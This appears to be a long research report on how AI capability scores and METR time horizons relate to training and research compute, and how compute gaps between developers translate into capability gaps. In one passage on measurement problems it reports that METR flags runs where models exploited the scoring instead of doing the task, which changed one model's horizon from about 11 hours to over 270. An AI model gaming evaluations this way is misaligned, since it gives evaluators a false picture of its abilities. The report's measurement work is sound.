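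There are too few pairs of models to show a trend, and no usable pair for 2026. Epoch AI's list has training compute estimates for two large Chinese models from that year, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but these differ by a factor of only 1.7. The list has no estimates for leading closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The two Llama pairs are the fairest comparison, since each holds the developer and the text constant. The gap for a tenfold difference in training compute falls from 15 points in 2023 to 11 in 2024, which agrees with the lower slope Ho and colleagues found for LLaMA 3.1. But each interval is about 20 points wide, and the two overlap almost completely. A true 30% fall in the slope between generations would change the gap by only 3 to 5 points.

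Among pairs of models from different developers, the gap per tenfold increase in compute varies more within a single year than between years. In 2025, it ranges from −4 to 5 points, compared with 8 for the two OpenAI models. In two of the nine pairs, the model with less compute is ahead. The average slope within families would predict gaps of 8 to 13 points for the compute ratios between developers, and all but one of the actual gaps are smaller than that. The exception, GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B, has the widest compute ratio, and its gap falls just inside the range.

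Part of the reason is probably that only some models have compute estimates. The models with less compute in these pairs are mostly from DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most efficient developers, which publish enough detail for Epoch AI to estimate their models' compute. People would rarely compare a weak model trained with little compute to the frontier. The table therefore probably understates how much capability a typical developer loses with a tenth of the compute.

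Small choices, such as which model version or ECI edition to use, also change individual gaps by several points. If the GPT-4 row used the March 2023 version, its gap would be 12.6 instead of 8.4. In the ECI table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the 2024 break, Llama 3-70B had 119.1 points and DeepSeek-V2 was 6.4 points ahead. In the later edition, Llama 3-70B has 122.6 and the difference is 2.0, although neither model had changed.

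The intervals in the table leave out errors in the compute estimates, some of which are large. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on assumptions about chip prices and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. For Grok 4, it assumed that xAI used 10% to 100% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and took a figure in the middle. Its interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-5 may have used 4 to 40 times the compute of gpt-oss-120b. The 9.3-point gap then works out to between 6 and 15 points per tenfold increase in compute.

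## METR time horizons and training compute

METR expresses a model's capability as a task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues plotted these time horizons only against release date, so others had to compare them with training compute.

The 2025 LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fitted a straight line to the logarithms of 50% time horizons from METR's chart and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. The elasticity was 0.694, so ten times the compute goes with a horizon about 5 times as long, but the fit was loose (R² = 0.73). A line through GPT models alone fitted much better and had an elasticity of 0.509, or a horizon 3.2 times as long for ten times the compute, but it had only four points.

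The "(kind of)" in the title is a caveat about algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B took roughly as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon, so something other than compute explains the difference. The user could not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, so the line shows both as the effect of compute.

Release date fit the horizons better than compute did. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports an R² of 0.98 for the fit on release date across the 15 frontier models in METR's original data. The comparison is biased toward release date, though, because including only models that were the best so far almost guarantees that horizons rise with time, but doesn't guarantee that they rise with compute. Epoch AI also had no compute estimates for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the Claude 4 models, so the compute fit left out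 much of the 2025 frontier.

The line has not extrapolated well. It reaches a horizon of 2.5 months at 10^31 FLOP, which the user estimated would take 500,000 Nvidia GB300 chips about a year. On the same slope, a 40-hour horizon would need at least 4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 80 times the estimate for Grok 4. According to press reports, the best models had reached about that horizon by November 2026. Their compute is undisclosed, but an 80-fold increase over Grok 4 in 16 months would be far faster than any growth Epoch AI has recorded.

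### Why the elasticity might be constant

Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the time horizon. They needed a reason to believe that the past relationship between compute and the horizon would continue, so they turned to theory.

They start by assuming that the horizon depends on compute and algorithms only through their product:

horizon = F(A × C)

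C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If A is 3, each operation does the work of three operations under the original methods. F can be any smooth function. A 1% rise in A therefore has the same effect as a 1% rise in C, and

growth rate of horizon = elasticity × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

Next they need to know what makes A grow. They borrow a standard model from economics, in which researchers produce ideas at a rate that depends on their inputs and on how many ideas they have already found. The only input here is experimental compute, E, which developers spend on trying out methods:

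growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. Progress slows when A^β grows faster than E^λ and speeds up when it grows more slowly, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at the pace compute has been growing, it settles within months.

Suppose also that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into

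growth rate of horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon grew at a roughly constant rate, and so did compute. If λ/β is constant too, the elasticity is the only quantity left, and it must have been constant as well. A function with a constant elasticity is a power law, so

horizon = constant × (A × C)^elasticity

For two models built with the same methods, A and the constant cancel:

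horizon 1 / horizon 2 = (C1 / C2)^elasticity

A fixed compute ratio therefore gives a fixed ratio of horizons. With the elasticity of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues found within model families, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has a horizon 2.8 times shorter, whether the rival's is 28 minutes or 28 hours. If the developer's methods are also a year out of date, the gap grows by another factor of 1.8, to about fivefold, based on the same framework's estimate that algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval roughly 2 to 37).

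The derivation infers the shape of F from two trends that both rose steadily, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their test on model families can't distinguish their theory from others with a constant elasticity. The theory also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs in the same proportion, because F depends only on the product A × C. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence against this from earlier work by Gundlach and others, who found that much algorithmic progress raises the scaling exponent and so helps larger runs more. This would widen the gap for a fixed compute ratio.

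Fogelson and colleagues also describe a mechanism that would produce a power law. If a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed, and each step fails with a small probability ε, then the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, and if the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute.

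This explains the shape of the relationship better than its size. By their calculation from the Chinchilla formula, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, whereas an elasticity of 0.45 implies that doubling the horizon takes only 4.6 times. Average loss on ordinary text may be a poor guide to how often a model makes errors during a programming task.

Their main point is that the gap in time horizon can persist while gaps in some other measures of the same ability shrink. They imagine two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right more often, while the other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can manage. If a follower's horizon is always a quarter of the leader's, and success falls off with task length at the rate typical of METR's tasks, then models with horizons of 15 minutes and 1 hour succeed on 20% and 50%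 of one-hour tasks. When the horizons reach 4 and 16 hours, the success rates on one-hour tasks are 80% and 94%. The first engineer will eventually see hardly any difference between the models, but the second can still give the leader's model tasks four times as long.

### Labour, software and steady growth

The theory leaves out research labour, a large simplification, so Whitfill and colleagues checked how much the omission matters. They added labour to the model as a second input to ideas, alongside experimental compute. They used weights previously estimated for OpenAI (about two thirds on labour) and assumed that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If the company also hires more slowly when it buys fewer chips, the slowdown is 50% again.

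That calculation counts human staff, but AI systems now do a growing share of research work. The same formula gives a very different answer if effective labour grows quickly. If compute grew fourfold a year and effective labour grew tenfold (an invented figure), halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by less than 30%.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain.

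The public can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that its measure covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

A doubled pace is still far from the software-only singularity that Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. But it contradicts the idea that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. How easily labour can replace compute is an open question, with estimates ranging from no substitution at all to easy substitution, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If a leader's better models speed up its own research and it keeps the results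 to itself, its A will pull away from a follower's, and the gap in horizons will widen even if the compute ratio stays the same.

The assumption of steady growth has held up worst. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizon's doubling time as 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon therefore grew 3.6-fold a year over the whole period, but 17-fold a year since 2024. Whitfill and colleagues had found that OpenAI's research compute and its horizon grew at nearly the same rate. Their theory could explain the faster trend only if research compute had also grown about 17-fold a year since 2024, and there is no evidence that it did.

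Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, so the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 26 to 61.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not represent equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

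Frontier models crossed that easy stretch mostly in 2024, which would make the trend look steeper than it was. This can't fully explain the steep trend, because progress stayed fast afterward. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 about nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

A flat stretch also affects the gap between two models. A modest difference in ability produces a large ratio of horizons when both models' horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes, and a smaller ratio once both are past 30 minutes. Even if each doubling of compute added the same amount of ability, the ratio of horizons for a fixed compute ratio would first rise and then fall.

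### The forecast under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues used their theory to project how time horizons would grow if compute grew more slowly. They took OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that the price of computation would keep falling at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about the historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards, and growth in the time horizon slows in proportion.

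A one-month horizon at a 50% success rate would arrive in 2029 under the old trend and in 2033 with the slowdown. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates because models would reach them later even under the old trend, so more of the progress toward them would occur during the slowdown.

Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. If the elasticity falls as compute grows, each doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, and a developer has to reach that multiple while its compute is growing slowly. Whitfill and colleagues therefore call their main results a lower bound on the delay if returns are diminishing. The evidence for a falling elasticity is weak, as the fits within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 showed.

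The slowdown in compute has not begun, so its effect is untested, but the baseline already looks too slow. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The figure reported in November was about a work week. If the horizon keeps doubling every three to four months, it would reach a work month in two doublings, around the middle of 2027. The theory could still be right that a slowdown in compute would proportionally slow whatever trend prevails. But it can't be used to predict dates without a growth rate, and that rate has changed for reasons outside the model.

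### Comparing the elasticities

The slopes for the Epoch Capabilities Index can be turned into elasticities as well. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that relates their capability number to METR's horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

It gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 37 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 181 for GPT-5, compared with 3.5, 60 and 214 in METR's enlarged suite. Capability rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so the elasticity of time horizon with respect to compute is 3.69 × k. This elasticity is 0.62 using the average k within the three Llama families (0.168), and 0.81 using the k for all models with compute estimates (0.22).

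| Models | How the horizon was obtained | Elasticity | Horizon ratio for ten times the compute | Compute needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, one slope within families | Rough METR runs and benchmark scores | 0.45 | 2.8 | 4.6× |
| Four GPT models | METR's chart | 0.51 | 3.2 | 3.9× |
| LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, average slope | Capability formula | 0.62 | 4.2 | 3.1× |
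| All models in the LessWrong regression | METR's chart | 0.69 | 4.9 | 2.7× |
| All models with compute estimates in Ho and colleagues' data | Capability formula | 0.81 | 6.5 | 2.4× |

Algorithmic progress accounts for much of the spread in the elasticity estimates. The two pooled estimates, 0.69 and 0.81, are the highest, and they include gains from better methods between the oldest model and the newest. The frontier trend gives an even higher figure. If the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year and training compute grows about 4.4-fold, which is within Epoch AI's range for frontier models, the elasticity is about 0.87. The 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%. Reducing 0.87 by 46% gives 0.47, close to the figure within families. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because such shares depend on an assumed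 elasticity.

The GPT line should also be too steep, since OpenAI's methods improved a lot between its early and later models. It is nearly as flat as the line within families, but that may be chance, since it is based on only four points. Most of its models are also below the easy stretch that Fithian found, in a range where a given gain in ability lengthens the horizon less.

The two estimates within families differ for more mundane reasons. Whitfill and colleagues used scaled compute instead of raw figures, and the only Llama family they included is the one with the lowest slope in Ho and colleagues' data. Converting the average of 9 ECI points per tenfold step with Epoch AI's rule of 5 points per doubling, instead of the formula, lowers the estimate from 0.62 to 0.54.

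For a developer that knows its rival's methods and has a tenth of its compute, a slope of 0.45 to 0.62 seems reasonable, which would make its time horizon a third to a quarter as long as its rival's. The steeper slopes apply to a developer that also lags in methods. None of the estimates includes models released after the middle of 2025. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already lay above a line through the older GPT models.

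### Reading gaps between models from 2026

A ratio of 3 or 4 between two models' horizons is large on METR's scale only if METR can measure both horizons well, which it can no longer do for the strongest models. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only 5 of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

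The uncertainty was already large below that limit. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, a difference that would require between 40 and 260 times as much compute at elasticities between 0.45 and 0.69. Comparisons between models are more reliable than single values, but when models complete nearly every task, their ranking depends on the few they fail. Cotra wrote that it had become really hard to tell capability levels apart in this range.

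Cheating also complicates the measurement. METR runs each model six times on every task, flags runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and has several people review them. The choice of how to count these runs used to matter little, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, it changed the horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270. If compute alone produced a gap that large between two models, their training compute would have to differ by at least a factor of a hundred.

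METR has since updated its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives results for public models and, in its full title, describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The new suite has tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did, which should raise the longest horizon METR can measure.

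METR has also tested models on more open-ended tasks, where they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on checkable software tasks is weak evidence of the gap between developers on this kind of work, since one developer's models could be far behind another's on the software tasks while both are equally poor at the open-ended ones.

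Calculating horizons from the ECI avoids METR's ceiling. Ho and colleagues' formula converts Claude Fable 5's 162.5 points to a horizon of about 22 hours, and the upper end of its 90% interval is only 2.8 times the lower end. But the interval leaves out the error in the formula, which nobody has been able to check at such long horizons.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that horizons extrapolated from the ECI are much longer than those OpenAI and Google observe when their staff use AI on real research. Ratios between models would not change if the overestimate were the same multiple for every model, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated horizon did. A given difference in ECI may therefore correspond to a smaller ratio of horizons on real work.

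Comparing a capability gap with a compute gap also requires compute estimates. Even in 2025, when these existed, comparing a single pair of models was uninformative. On METR's old suite, Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes (confidence interval 48 to 235) and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes (68 to 281). Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 had used about eight times as much compute, so an elasticity of 0.45 would have made its horizon 2.6 times as long as GPT-5's. The intervals were wide enough to hide part of that lead, though probably not to reverse it.

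The leading closed models of 2026 have no training compute estimates, so their time horizons can't be compared with their compute. METR's measurements can distinguish these models from those of a year or two earlier, whose horizons are tens of times shorter, but can't establish whether one 2026 frontier model has a horizon three times as long as another's. A tenfold difference in training compute should produce roughly that gap.

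## Models whose training compute is undisclosed or spent after pretraining

Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record on the ECI, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI has published a training compute estimate for only one of them, GPT-5. It has estimates for all five earlier record-holders, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any regression of capability on compute therefore leaves out most frontier models released after mid-2024. The remaining models are mostly open-weight, and their developers often publish the parameter and token counts.

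For o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI concluded only that training probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that OpenAI and Google had the chips and had presumably built on models already at that scale. No public estimate seems to exist for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI suggests that closed developers release few models below 10^25 FLOP, so even full disclosure would leave few small closed models to compare with the large ones when estimating how capability changes with training compute.

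Some of the older compute estimates are less useful than they look because Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores. It did this for four of the five early record-holders in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, although it also has a cost-based estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then used the curve to convert the other model's score into a compute estimate. The final estimate was the median over all benchmarks.

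When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V2 is unusually capable for its compute, and the method assigns every unusual model the compute of a more typical one. Models whose compute is estimated this way therefore lie close to the line in a regression.

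### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher on the ECI (150.0 against 137.6), but OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier GPT generation had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

According to Epoch AI, developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods made post-training much more productive, so that tripling its compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2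 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data and notes that the saving depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which cost more on a large model, and people first have to design and collect good training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this "a big disaster". Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude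 3.5 Sonnet, scores 3 points below GPT-4.5 on the ECI.

The compute figures behind this comparison are unreliable. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. That is about three times GPT-4's figure and almost the same as Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5, which would mean GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 used about the same amount of compute. But Epoch AI also expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as is widely assumed, the estimate from benchmark scores is only about a third of the true amount.

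In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the Substack writer tmychow fitted benchmark scores against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Tmychow then extrapolated from GPT-4, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute, and found that GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend. The trend may be easy to match because Meta used its largest model to improve the smaller ones, which flattens the Llama slope.

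On the ECI, GPT-4.5 is 11.4 points above the March 2023 version of GPT-4. At the average slope within model families, a tenfold increase in compute accounts for 9 of those points, which leaves 2.4 points for two years of better methods. This small remainder suggests that most of the progress in methods over those years was in reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not have. GPT-5, which had that training, is 12.4 points above GPT-4.5. To match that gain through pretraining at the same slope, OpenAI would have needed about 24 times GPT-4.5's compute.

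Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the compute used for post-training was growing too fast to stay small for long. No public estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute exists to test this prediction.

### What a FLOP of reinforcement learning buys

A single figure for training compute works as a measure only if a FLOP buys about the same capability wherever the developer spends it. One can drop this assumption by giving each phase its own slope:

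capability = a + k1 × log10(pretraining compute) + k2 × log10(post-training compute)

Epoch AI judges that tripling pretraining compute and tripling post-training compute are about equally useful. If a tenfold increase in either adds 9 ECI points, tripling post-training compute always adds 4.3 points, but how much it raises total training compute depends on how large post-training already was.

| Post-training share of training compute | Increase in the total from tripling it | ECI points per tenfold increase in the total |
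|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02× | about 500 |
| 10% | 1.2× | 54 |
| 50% | 2× | 14 |

The apparent slope falls from 500 to 14 even though neither underlying slope has changed. By this formula, a developer with a fixed amount of compute would do best to split it evenly between pretraining and post-training. Moving from a 1% post-training share towards an even split therefore brings a large one-time gain. Epoch AI cites one estimate that compute for reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. Any further growth in post-training compute would then raise the total about as fast.

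The split between pretraining and later training also affects the gap between two developers. If a leader has ten times a follower's total training compute and both divide it in the same proportions, the leader is 18 points ahead under the formula. If the leader uses 99% of its compute for pretraining and the follower uses half, the gap is about 5 points.

Few developers disclose how they divide training compute between pretraining and post-training. According to Epoch AI's figures, reasoning training accounted for about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's total training compute. For Grok 4, Epoch AI had to assume a split. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. The post concludes that this is now true of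 frontier developers in general and cites DeepSeek-R1 as a sign of the shift, but R1's 15% hardly supports that. DataHub has a March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database with a separate column for post-training compute, so researchers could fit separate slopes for pretraining and post-training compute if enough developers published the numbers.

Evidence on how capability grows with reinforcement learning compute is also thin, according to Epoch AI, which thinks the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, a slope fitted to those two models would be out of date.

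Compute used to train one model can also improve another. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash by distillation from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash's training compute therefore implicitly includes Pro's. Flash looks remarkably efficient if one counts only its own training, but if one counts Pro's as well, it used more compute than Pro and is less capable. Neither way of counting is clearly right, and the same problem arises whenever a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one.

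### One model, several scores

Reasoning models can also use more computation on each answer, which raises their scores without any change in training compute. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. They share a design and presumably most of their pretraining, but Epoch AI's table lists their ECI scores as 139.0 and 144.8, respectively. At 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that difference corresponds to about a fourfold increase.

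OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that work longer on each question. GPT-5 Pro is only 0.3 points above GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro is 3.0 points above GPT-5.5, about what doubling the training compute would add. These Pro models set five of the thirteen records since September 2024. A gap between one company's Pro model and another company's standard model partly reflects how much compute each was willing to use per answer. A developer with few chips may be unable to give its users as much compute per answer, so it can fall behind in practice even if it trained an equally good model.

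Extra computation at answering time can replace some training but not all of it. For tasks a model can solve with more of this computation, Epoch AI says that adding it often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks it couldn't solve before, however long it worked on them. Comparing models at equal cost per task would remove some of the distortion, but it would hide the tasks that only the more heavily trained model can do.

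### How errors in compute flatten a slope

Even where estimates exist, errors in them make the fitted slope too low. Suppose a model's estimated log compute is its true log compute plus a random error unrelated to its capability. The errors spread the points sideways on the plot, but the differences in capability stay the same, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

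V is the variance of true log10 compute among the models, and E is the variance of the errors. GPT-4 gives an idea of the size of E. The top of the 90% interval for GPT-4's compute is about 5.4 times the bottom, a width of 0.73 on a log10 scale. A normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the error is about 0.22. The other rows below are calculated the same way from the bands of Epoch AI's confidence labels.

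| Typical error in compute | Standard deviation (log10) | Models spread by 1.0 | Models spread by 0.5 | Models spread by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As for GPT-4 | 0.22 | 95% | 84% | 65% |
| "Confident" (factor of 3) | 0.29 | 92% | 75% | 52% |
| "Likely" (factor of 10) | 0.61 | 73% | 40% | 20% |
| "Speculative" (factor of 31) | 0.91 | 55% | 23% | 10% |

The percentages show the fitted slope as a share of the true slope, and "spread" is the standard deviation of true log compute. With a true slope of 9 points and errors like GPT-4's, the fitted slope would be 8.6 for models with a spread of 1.0 and 5.9 for models with a spread of 0.3. Someone comparing an early generation of varied sizes with a later one of similar sizes would conclude that the slope had fallen by about a third, when it hadn't changed.

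Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If they were spread evenly between one and three times on a log scale, the standard deviation would be 0.14 orders of magnitude, and estimation errors as large as GPT-4's would reduce the fitted slope to about 28% of its true value. Compute estimates have also become less certain as developers disclosed less, which further lowers the slopes fitted to later models.

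Adding release date to the regression makes the problem worse. Compute and date rise together, so controlling for date removes some of the true variation in compute but leaves the errors as large as before. If date explained three quarters of the variance in true compute among models spread by 0.5, the regression would recover 56% of the slope instead of 84%. This could be one reason why Ho and colleagues' regression on both compute and date implied a k of only about 0.12.

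If Epoch AI assumed too high a utilisation for every model, all the estimates would be too high by the same factor and the slope wouldn't change. Such an error also can't explain the fall in slope from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1, because Meta published the sizes and token counts. Inferring compute from benchmark scores, however, pulls the slope towards that of the curve Epoch AI used for the inference.

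The flattening can be corrected by dividing the fitted slope by the fraction of the true slope that remains. With errors like GPT-4's and a true spread of 0.3, this raises a fitted slope of 5.9 to about 9. But the correction also multiplies the slope's uncertainty by the same factor, and it depends on the true spread, which nobody knows for closed models.

### Total research compute as the measure

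Because the final training run has become so hard to measure, one could compare developers by all the compute they use for research. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted, which would put the two models in the expected order. It bases this on OpenAI's spending on research compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Outsiders can often estimate a company's total compute from its finances or its data centres' power supply, even when it discloses nothing about individual models. Export limits also restrict a company's total supply of chips, which it can divide between experiments and training as it likes.

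In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Using the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, they estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

The compute ratio depends on which spending is counted. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute ($5 billion against $141 million), but only about 15 times as much on final training runs. A 10-point capability gap would equal 6.5 points per tenfold increase in compute by the first measure and 8.5 by the second. The second ratio is also uncertain, because about 40% of MiniMax's final training spending went to Hailuo 02, a video model. Excluding the Hailuo models raises that ratio to about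 28.

Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. If so, a ratio of total research compute exaggerates the follower's disadvantage. MiniMax's high share fits this idea but Z.ai's share doesn't. They consider three companies too few to settle the question. They also warn that spending is an imperfect measure of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run.

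Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that the largest developers used at the end of 2025, including what they needed to serve customers. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The table lists these estimates with the highest ECI that each developer had reached by then.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Best model by then | ECI |
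|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Grok 4 | 146.9 |

Except for Meta, the companies rank in the same order by compute and by capability. A line through the other four rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, and adding Meta raises this to 25. Both slopes are far above the 9 points within model families, probably because the companies with the most chips differ in other ways too. The companies' compute differs by less than threefold, so the slope can't be precise. Compute can also take time to improve released models. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and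 scored 152.6, almost 20 points more than Llama 4 Maverick, so Meta was presumably using some of its chips in December on models that nobody outside could yet test.

OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Over the same period, its best model's ECI score rose from 126.2 to 142.7 and then 155.1. That is about 29 points per tenfold increase in compute in the first year and 19 in the second. The first figure includes the jump from OpenAI's first reasoning models. The second probably understates the gain per tenfold increase in research compute, because a larger share of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers in 2025 than in 2024. Since there are only two intervals and both include gains from better methods, the drop from 29 to 19 is weak evidence that the gain per tenfold increase is falling.

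Counting chips by their FLOP capacity also works less well for newer kinds of training. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many answers, and the speed at which chips can do this depends heavily on their memory and the connections between them. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Developers with the same FLOP capacity could therefore differ considerably in how much reinforcement learning they can do, depending on their chips.

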